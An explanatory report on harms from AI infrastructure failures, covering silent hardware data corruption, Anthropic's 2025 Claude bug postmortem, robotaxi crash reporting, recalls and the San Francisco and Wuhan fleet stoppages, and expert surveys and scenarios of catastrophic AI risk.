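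Both studies may underestimate the damage from real faults. Huang and colleagues mostly flipped one bit at a time, and Tyagi and colleagues weighted their results towards single flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a commercial GPU down to its logic gates and found that most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same model weight, one model's average accuracy was 61.9 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent after a single flip.

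*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test of an image-recognition chip in a proton beam. In one run, the chip's first 61 results were as expected, and then it labelled the next 39 images "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. Each result arrived in the usual 23 to 24 milliseconds, the software reported no error, and the power supply looked normal.

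A similar fault could be dangerous in a driverless car. Driving systems process new camera images many times a second, so the next image may correct a single mistake. But those 39 wrong results lasted about 0.9 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel nearly 13 metres. Other sensors or a second computer might catch the error, though a computer board that fails outright is easier to detect. The experiment gives no failure rate for ordinary driving, because a proton beam is far more intense than natural radiation.

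### When Claude's answers got worse

Faults in the software that runs a model can also look like a change in the model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained about poor answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
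- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI accelerators, made very unlikely words seem likely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. To write each word, Claude ranks the possible next words by probability. A shortcut for finding the top candidates sometimes dropped the most probable one.

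The compiler bug was especially hard to find. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and debugging tools could change the result. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause. Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

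In its *Model output quality* (2025) notice of 9 September, Anthropic said that the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Both this and the figure of 16 per cent, published eight days later, can be accurate, because the notice describes a month and the later figure a single hour. But the notice would have misled a user affected in that hour.

Anthropic promised more sensitive quality tests, run continuously on the live service. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism is partly fair for the compiler bug, because a small test with a known right answer can reveal a dropped word more directly than a general score for answer quality. But the test would need to cover the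 settings that triggered the fault.

These were not hardware faults, because no chip was broken. They do pass the correct-output test, because the same weights would have produced the intended answers on properly working servers. Users could not tell the difference. The same confusion arose in 2026, when a bug in the programming tool Claude Code made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (Willison, 2026).

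### Catching wrong results

Operators can test their machines, repeat calculations or add checksums, which are extra totals used to detect errors. Each method takes computing time and misses some faults.

Among defective servers of one widely used type, Google's tests before deployment found only 12 per cent. Later tests, run while machines were idle or under repair, found 29 per cent. Investigations of suspicious events found 49 per cent, and checks inside important applications caught the remaining 10 per cent. Most of the defective machines could therefore have done real work before Google identified them. Mitra and colleagues also report that manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36 per cent of the suspect chips Google returned for analysis.

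Meta runs the same short training job on many servers and compares the results. This works only if healthy servers give identical results, so engineers have to turn off some faster calculation methods during the test.

Repeating every calculation would roughly double the amount of computing. Huang and colleagues propose repeating only the calculations for the first word of an answer, which detected 82 per cent of harmful faults in their tests and made users wait 3.4 per cent longer for that word. But they tested one-off errors, and a permanently defective chip might make the same mistake twice, so the second calculation should ideally run on another chip.

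Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each training step. In a job with 100 groups, this would add about 1 per cent to the computing but check each group only once every 100 steps.

Checksums take less computation than a full repeat. In the earlier example, the columns of the input add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these totals by the weights gives 62 and 72, which are also the column totals of the correct output. If the chip gets 58 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error. This check does not catch a weight that had already changed in memory, because both calculations would use the same wrong weight. Real models also round their numbers, so the totals rarely match exactly. The operator has to ignore small differences, so the check can miss small errors.

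Evidence on checksums is mixed. In tests with artificial bit flips, Huang and colleagues prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss by using checksums on less than a third of the matrix calculations. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably detect errors on their faulty servers and concluded that repeating calculations may be the best solution. Ma and colleagues' result is the better guide for data centres because they tested real faults.

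Newer methods protect only the most sensitive parts of training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors were especially persistent in the calculations that decide which earlier words a model should attend to. Repeating those calculations and adding two other safeguards increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. On a 54-day training run, that would add roughly one to four days. Altenbernd and Wiesner instead repeat the latest training step when a change to the weights looks suspicious. This takes little extra computation when errors are rare, but it can miss errors too small to look unusual.

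Attackers can also induce memory errors deliberately, so an operator cannot assume that every flipped bit is an accident.

### Has such a fault injured anyone?

None of these studies reports an injury, and the MRI example from Lin and Zhang is only an illustration.

A crude calculation suggests that such injuries could happen but would be rare. Suppose 100,000 accelerators analyse medical scans continuously, and 100 of them corrupt data at the median rate Google found. Each of the 100 would produce about eight wrong outputs a year, for a total of about 800. If one in 18 changed a diagnosis, as in Huang and colleagues' yes-or-no test, there would be about 44 wrong diagnoses a year. A model that was right 99 per cent of the time on perfect hardware would make that many mistakes in 4,400 scans. The estimate would be far too low if some chips failed like the one in the proton beam, which gave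 the same wrong answer repeatedly.

It would also be hard to prove that a hardware fault caused such an injury, because the result would look like an ordinary model error. Investigators would need the original scan, the exact version of the model and a record of which chip processed the scan. They could then repeat the analysis on that chip and on a healthy one, but an intermittent fault might not recur during the test.

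## Driverless vehicles: crashes, recalls, fires and fleet stoppages

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes and safety defects to the vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA. The reports cover the whole vehicle, from its tyres to its driving software, but they seldom separate harm caused by failed hardware from harm caused by bad driving decisions. They also leave out the events in which infrastructure has mattered most so far, when many cars stopped at once and blocked the road.

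### What a crash report contains

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a pedestrian or cyclist. Under a 2025 amendment, they report most less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeded $1,000. The order also covers serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible.

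A crash report describes what happened but usually not why. It gives the speed, the weather, the damage and what each vehicle was doing, along with a short narrative that the company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Reports cover crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light and those in which the robotaxi runs the light.

NHTSA's crash report form has no field for a failed component. If a camera failed and a robotaxi braked hard, causing a van to run into it, the report would probably describe a rear-end collision. Investigators would need the car's internal logs to tell whether it braked because of the broken camera or because the software mistook a shadow for a person. NHTSA also warns that reports can be incomplete and that the totals are not adjusted for fleet size or distance driven.

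Crash reports do not cover incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, separately collects counts of "stoppage events", defined as stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Fortune reported the analysis in November 2026.

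Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human crash rate is partly an estimate because people do not report every minor crash to the police and analysts usually add a number for the missing ones. If a third of the 100 human crashes came from this adjustment, removing it would leave 18 Waymo crashes against 67 human ones, still a reduction of 73 per cent. Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected in 270 million miles.

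The 18 include every injury crash, whatever its cause, so broken sensors and computers cannot be injuring many people in collisions with this fleet. But an average over past miles is weak evidence about a fault that has not yet happened and could disable hundreds of cars at once.

The average also leaves out harm that does not involve a collision. At a San Francisco hearing on the December 2025 blackout, a Waymo official began with a similar statistic, an 88 per cent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city's supervisors had called the hearing to discuss blocked streets, which that figure does not measure.

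### Recalls that look electrical

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the product and fix the defect. For a robotaxi fleet, the recall is usually a software update, because the company owns the cars.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), on a recall website that copies NHTSA's public data, lists the affected component as "Electrical System", although the defect it describes is entirely a driving decision. Waymo had no permanent remedy at the time, so it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps.

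The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 driving systems that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps in April. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's report calls the component "5th Generation ADS", but recall listings put this one under "Electrical System" too.

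Counting recalled vehicles by component would therefore add 7,662 to the total for electrical faults, although neither recall describes an electrical fault. It would also count many cars twice, because Waymo's fleet had about 3,000 vehicles in February.

The table sorts eight recalls by the defect that the manufacturer described. It is a selection, not a complete list.

| Recall | Vehicles | Defect described | Type |
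|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Car may pull over after a crash when it should stay still | Driving behaviour |
| Tesla, December 2023 | about 2 million | Autopilot does too little to keep drivers attentive | Driver supervision |
| Tesla, January 2025 | about 239,000 | Short circuit can disable the car's computer and its rear-view image | Hardware |
| Tesla, February 2025 | about 376,000 | Overstressed circuit board can cut power-steering assistance | Hardware |
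| Waymo, May 2025 | about 1,200 | Car may hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Driving behaviour |
| Waymo, December 2025 | about 3,000 | Car may pass a stopped school bus | Driving behaviour |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Car may drive into standing water | Driving behaviour |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Car may drive at speed into a construction zone | Driving behaviour |

Five of the eight recalls concern driving behaviour and two concern hardware, but the two hardware recalls cover almost 50 times as many cars as the five driving-behaviour recalls combined. Tesla sells large numbers of cars to the public, while Waymo and Cruise ran small fleets of their own.

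Like the component label, the type of remedy doesn't reliably show whether a defect is in the hardware or the software. Tesla dealt with the overstressed steering boards by changing the software. For the short circuits, it changed how the computer powers up and replaced computers that had already failed. Both were hardware faults, so treating every software update as evidence of a software defect would misclassify them.

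Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Both concerned driving behaviour, one at closed freeway lanes and the other under manual traffic control, in which a person directs traffic by hand. The first recall suggests that the June update had not fully solved the problem with freeway closures.

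Some hardware faults in robotaxis may be recorded under the carmaker's name instead of the operator's. Waymo's fleet includes the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car. In 2024 Jaguar recalled about 2,760 I-PACEs from the 2019 model year because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. A search for Waymo's recalls would not find this one, even if Waymo owned some of the recalled cars.

### Battery fires

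Electric cars seem to catch fire less often than petrol cars. Sweden's civil contingencies agency counted 3.8 fires per 100,000 electric and hybrid cars in 2022, against 68 per 100,000 cars of all fuel types. Part of the gap exists because electric cars are newer on average, and old cars burn more often. The figure of 68 also includes arson. But age and arson are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

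At the Swedish rate, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis would have a fire about once every nine years. But Waymo (2026) reported in February that its robotaxis were driving more than four million miles a week. That is about 69,000 miles a year for each car, roughly ten times what an average Swedish car covers. If fire risk rises in proportion to distance, the fleet would have about one fire a year.

Battery fires are rarer but harder to put out. The battery sits in a sealed case under the floor, so water cools it slowly. Tesla has advised fire crews that cooling a burning car battery may take 11,000 to 30,000 litres of water, several times what a petrol car fire usually needs. In August 2024 firefighters in California used about 190,000 litres on a crashed Tesla electric lorry, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. A driverless car also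 has nobody at the wheel to notice smoke and steer away from a building.

The best-known robotaxi fires were deliberate. Demonstrators burned at least six Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Activists claimed that the police had access to the cars' camera recordings. Waymo suspended its service downtown. These fires pass the correct-output test because the cars would have burned however well they drove. They show that a parked robotaxi can release toxic smoke in a crowd, but not how often batteries fail. In May 2025, a Pony.ai robotaxi caught fire on a road in Beijing, apparently by accident. GDN Online reported no injuries.

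### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout appears to be a count of stoppages, not cars. In a January filing to the state commission, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stoppages among 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first withheld the number as confidential.

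Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) give enough detail to reconstruct the day's events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic signals are dark, but Waymo sees no notable problems |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins bringing cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
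| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistance rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5.14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance that a stalled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5.43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

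The first blockage came more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably did not cause it. That car had reached an active fire scene, and it may have stopped for the same reasons that robotaxis have blocked emergency crews when there was no power cut.

Waymo said the car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops. It also pointed out that some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because a car stuck in ordinary traffic can meet the definition. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show how long the streets were blocked. A two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo has not published the durations or locations.

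The city's evidence is specific about individual events but very incomplete. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. Staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number was probably higher. SFMTA also acknowledged that it could not easily separate delays caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout, which had already jammed the streets.

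During the power cut, emergency dispatchers also struggled to get through on Waymo's telephone hotline for police and fire crews. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One waited 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. Dispatchers had had the same problem on 8 June 2025, when the city's emergency operations centre was activated. They made five calls without an effective response, until the mayor sent Waymo a text message. Waymo therefore had six months' warning of the hotline's weakness before the power cut made it more dangerous.

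### What remote assistance can do

Waymo withheld its staffing ratio from San Francisco's supervisors, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty on the day of the blackout, or how many of those were busy with other cities.

The agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo says they advise the cars and do not steer them. Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Most of the 70 or so agents could therefore advise a car at a dark junction, but they could not clear the street if the car still did not move.

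That division of work is meant to protect passengers from both bad advice and a poor connection. All seven companies in a US Senate inquiry said their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. The Office of Senator Markey, which ran the inquiry, said an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this. The inquiry also found that the companies tolerated different amounts of delay on the link between car and agent.

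A car that follows advice too readily might drive into danger because an agent misread the scene, while a car that rejects too much advice stays where it is. More agents would shorten the wait for an answer but would solve neither problem.

### How a queue grows

A small excess of requests over replies can produce long delays. Suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and agents answer 40. The queue grows by 20 a minute:

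20 × 30 = 600 requests waiting after 30 minutes

At 40 answers a minute, a car that joins the queue at that point waits:

600 / 40 = 15 minutes

Waymo has not published its request rates, so these numbers are invented. But they are plausible for a staff of 70, each of whom would need to answer one request every 105 seconds.

The queue remains after the surge ends. If requests fall to 20 a minute, agents reduce the backlog by 20 a minute and take another half an hour to clear it. This may help explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended its service.

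The calculation does exaggerate in one respect. A car waiting for an answer is not driving to the next dark junction, so it sends no new requests. Suppose all 829 cars were in the area at once and together sent 60 requests a minute while moving. As cars stop, the rate falls. It matches the 40 answers a minute when two-thirds of the cars are still moving:

829 × 40 / 60 ≈ 553 cars moving, 276 waiting

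A new request would then take about seven minutes instead of 15, and the queue would stop growing, but 276 cars would still be standing in the street.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In images of the blackout, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line sent its request last, agents who took requests in the order they arrived would first handle the cars behind it, which could not move. A better system would put the front car first, or whichever car was blocking an ambulance. Waymo told the supervisors it had since created a way to prioritise urgent problems.

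Waymo has also tried to prevent the queue with the outage updates, which should make its cars send fewer requests, and an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, cutting requests from 60 to 40 a minute would stop the queue from forming. Increasing the number of agents by half would have the same effect, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, nevertheless wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on far more people in an emergency. He contrasted the 50-minute wait with the 30 seconds that he said state law requires.

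### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries.

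Some passengers stayed in their cars on elevated roads for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but traffic was passing close by. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* cites one passenger, Lu Guanggu, who said his calls to customer service went unanswered. After about 30 minutes, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Videos showed other vehicles running into stopped robotaxis, so the absence of injuries may have been partly luck.

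Passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One reached an agent within about ten seconds and left the car safely, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to phone customer service more than 20 times, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from 凤凰网科技, the technology pages of the Chinese news site Phoenix. Both accounts could be true if the passenger who got through quickly pressed the button before everyone else did, or if the fault was intermittent.

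The official cause remains "system failure", a term too broad to identify what went wrong. The day after the police statement, a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation. By early September, neither the city nor Baidu had explained the cause or said what Baidu had changed.

Most informed guesses involve a communications failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars stopped together. The recorded message about the network supports his view. A July commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud, but gives no source. A faulty software update or a bad command from the central system could also have stopped many cars at once, and either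 might be described as a network issue in a recorded message.

In April, after the Baidu outage, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. Regulators also suspended new permits nationwide, so companies could not add cars or enter new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Both reports of the suspension rely on unnamed sources. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped.

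The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that the national review ended in late June and that some cities began issuing permits again in July. By early August, passengers could call Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, although some passengers in one district waited a long time without finding a car.

OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) reports that the authorities also proposed changes to the road safety law that would set out driverless-car makers' responsibilities. 唐 and 周 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*, that a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving takes effect in July 2027. According to the July commentary, a late draft required cars to cope on their own when remote assistance fails.

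That requirement would make sense whatever went wrong in Wuhan. But regulators elsewhere cannot learn much from an unpublished investigation. They should ask companies about backup networks if the cause was a broken mobile connection, or whether they test updates on a few cars first if it was a bad software update.

### Infrastructure failure, design failure or both

A power cut triggered the stoppage in San Francisco, but Waymo's design also contributed, because its cars sent a surge of requests when the lights at junctions went out. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. His description fits the long queue and the unanswered hotline better than "infrastructure failure" does, but it fits the cars' behaviour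 less well, because their software made them wait in a traffic lane.

An infrastructure failure alone may have triggered the Wuhan stoppage, but the cars' design determined how they responded. Zhu argued that they should have pulled over instead of stopping in live lanes. The Stanford proposal's expected condition would require any car that could still reach the roadside to do so.

The argument for stopping at once is that a car's systems may not detect how badly it has failed. An industry source quoted by the Chinese press described the stops in Wuhan as a protective response to a self-check. If a car's sensors are no longer reliable, moving across a lane of traffic could be more dangerous than standing still. Pulling over can also injure people. Cruise recalled its cars in 2023 after one of them, following a collision in San Francisco, tried to leave the road with a pedestrian trapped underneath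 and dragged her about 20 feet.

A car that detects a person underneath it, or cannot determine whether anyone is there, should not move. But a car that has lost only its network connection should be able to drive to the next safe place to stop, because the lost connection need not affect its sensors or brakes. If Baidu's cars had only lost contact with the cloud, stopping on an elevated road was a design failure, even though the communications fault came first.

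Waymo and San Francisco disagree about how regulators should respond to the blackout. In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety issue for the state commission's new rules to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The city wants mandatory emergency plans, tested in exercises with local agencies and scaled to the size of the fleet. Waymo's changes may well prevent the same problems in a similar blackout, but the city is more concerned about larger fleets and larger disasters. An earthquake could block roads, start fires, and cut power and telephone service at the same time.

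Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that when a company responds badly to a blackout, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. Waymo's outage updates would be a good test case. The cars presumably learn about regional power outages over the mobile network, so a disaster that also disabled the network could keep the warning from reaching them.

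## How large experts think these harms could become

There are no records of a catastrophic AI infrastructure failure, so estimates of the worst case come from expert judgement and scenarios.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

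Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or put themselves forward. About 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts are.

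The survey covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT scheme, including environmental harm. For each risk in their own field, experts estimated how likely five levels of harm were by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among them. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or environmental devastation across a continent.

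The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for environmental harm and for the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
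| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

The 17 per cent figure comes from the trade publication PPC Land, which misreports the panel's most common concern, so it may be unreliable. If it is right, environmental harm ranks high in the second scenario mainly because experts expected mitigation to reduce it less than it would reduce the other risks.

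Environmental harm was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which takes all five levels into account. False information was among them, even though the experts gave it a lower probability of catastrophe than environmental harm, so they must have considered milder outcomes more likely for environmental harm than for false information. When all 272 experts could name the three risks that worried them most, environmental harm was not among the five most common choices.

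### How far the experts disagreed

Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. If one of them changed their answer from 0 to 100 per cent, the average would rise by about three points.

The 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks produced a 95 per cent interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, or about 6 points either side of the average. If the environmental experts disagreed equally strongly, their smaller number would widen this to nearly 10 points:

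6.2 × √(84 / 34) ≈ 9.7

The business-as-usual figure could then be anywhere from about 7 to 27 per cent. That range is too wide to rank environmental harm reliably against most of the other risks in the table.

The written comments also show disagreement about what to count. One expert expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with good environmental management. Another called environmental risk "already severe without AI" and thought AI added a significant portion. An expert who rated the whole environmental crisis would give a higher figure than one who rated only AI's contribution.

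### What the word "catastrophic" covers

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to rate each risk by the highest level it reached on any of them. A financial loss alone can therefore put a risk in the same category as one that causes a million deaths.

The severity rating for air pollution can depend on whether experts measure the harm in deaths or money. In Han and colleagues' high-growth scenario, the health cost of US data centres rises from $6.7 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2028. If it kept growing at the same rate, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $110 billion, with about 6,600 deaths. The deaths alone would count as "severe", a level that extends to a million deaths. The $110 billion would make the same pollution "catastrophic" for an expert who treated the value economists place on lost lives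 as a financial loss.

If AI were responsible for a fifth of the cost, its share would be $22 billion. That falls in a gap in the scale, between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic losses, which begin at $100 billion. One expert, commenting on job losses, asked which category to choose for an amount in this gap.

Climate change is a less likely route to catastrophe by 2030. Even if coal supplied all 378 terawatt-hours that the United Nations University report projects AI will use that year, the emissions would be less than 1 per cent of the world total. The panel's estimate seems too high if it means that AI will devastate a continent within five years, but it is easier to defend if most experts had financial losses in mind.

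MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety guidelines as an example. But they note that dam engineers can draw on past failures and physical models of a particular dam, while the Delphi figures are averages of personal beliefs. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The ratings are useful evidence of what this group feared and which risks it thought hardest to reduce, but insurers and regulators cannot use them to determine how often a disaster will occur.

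### Infrastructure harms missing from the list

The survey used the MIT scheme, so it has the same gaps. Turbine exhaust fits reasonably well under environmental harm, but fires, grid disturbances, deaths on building sites and cancers among chip workers have no category of their own. Experts would have had to rate hardware faults that corrupt answers together with ordinary model errors.

The severity scale includes damage to infrastructure, with "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophe. An expert could therefore record a blackout caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack, but had no obvious place to record one that began when data centres disconnected from the grid.

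The panel also rated infrastructure providers among the groups least vulnerable to AI risks, with environmental harm as one of the exceptions. That group included both companies that run data centres and companies that supply data, which don't have turbines or battery rooms. The low rating is little evidence of how vulnerable people who work in data centres or live beside them are, because the group doesn't include them.

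### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

Scenarios can cover harms that a survey leaves out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks each of six risks into a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence. It then draws the steps between them as a flowchart and looks for places where someone could intervene. Its environmental example runs as follows:

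more demand for AI → more energy-intensive data centres → more carbon-intensive electricity → environmental harm

More efficient training and data centres would act near the start of this path, and clean electricity and carbon removal later on. The harm accumulates continuously, so there is no single event to prevent.

The hazard from biological weapons depends on what a model can do, which a developer can test before release. The same tests would not measure the environmental hazard, because it does not depend on the model's capability. A weak model trained on coal power could do more environmental damage than a highly capable one trained on wind power.

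The flowchart is useful for finding points of intervention, but this path ends at "environmental harm" of no stated size. It does not establish a catastrophic risk, which the paper defines as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. The paper compares this path to the historical case of refrigerants, which damaged the ozone layer and harmed people who had no part in making or using them, but the comparison does not show that AI's emissions could do damage on a similar scale. The paper assigns no probabilities and describes each path as only one of many possible scenarios.

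In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue for a stricter standard that requires separate evidence for each of the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the failure to recover. Three infrastructure scenarios look quite different when judged this way.

### A cascading blackout

Data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 3,800 MW of load in July 2026 without causing a blackout. A similar event could become catastrophic only if the loss made generators disconnect, the disturbance spread between regions, and the power stayed off for a long time.

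The first two steps are realistic. In April 2025 rising voltage made generators in Spain disconnect, which raised the voltage further, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. This feedback loop resembled the one in Virginia, though data centres did not cause the blackout.

The weakest part of the case for a catastrophic blackout is how long the outage would last. Operators in Spain and Portugal restored almost all supply within a day, and few people died. A blackout lasting weeks would be far more dangerous, because hospitals would run short of generator fuel and water pumps would stop. An outage that long would probably require widespread physical damage, for example to large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. Protective switches disconnect equipment to prevent such damage, so a sudden loss of load would cause it only if the switches failed in many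 places.

The Iberian blackout could arguably count as catastrophic on the Delphi scale, because two countries lost power. Predictions of catastrophe may not be comparable, since the word can refer to a day of disruption or to a million deaths.

### Losing AI services that people depend on

Harm could also become large if many hospitals or utilities rely on AI from the same provider. A fire, power cut or network fault could then stop the service for all of them at once, and staff could not do the work without it. Sienicki and Sienicki say more generally that shared models and infrastructure can turn isolated failures into correlated ones.

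A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike came close to this in July 2024. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The Delphi study's financial threshold is about 18 times that amount.

It would be much harder for an outage to cause a million deaths. About 170,000 people die in the world each day, so the outage would have to raise the global death rate by more than 80 per cent for a week.

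The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that nobody has a fallback. After the Daejeon fire, South Korean health officials could fall back on the telephone. But a utility can gradually lose its fallback if it stops training people to run its network by hand. Switching off the AI at a few hospitals or utilities in a planned exercise would give better evidence of whether staff could cope than asking experts would.

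### Military escalation over data centres

The third path starts with a government that fears a rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain decisive power through AI. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

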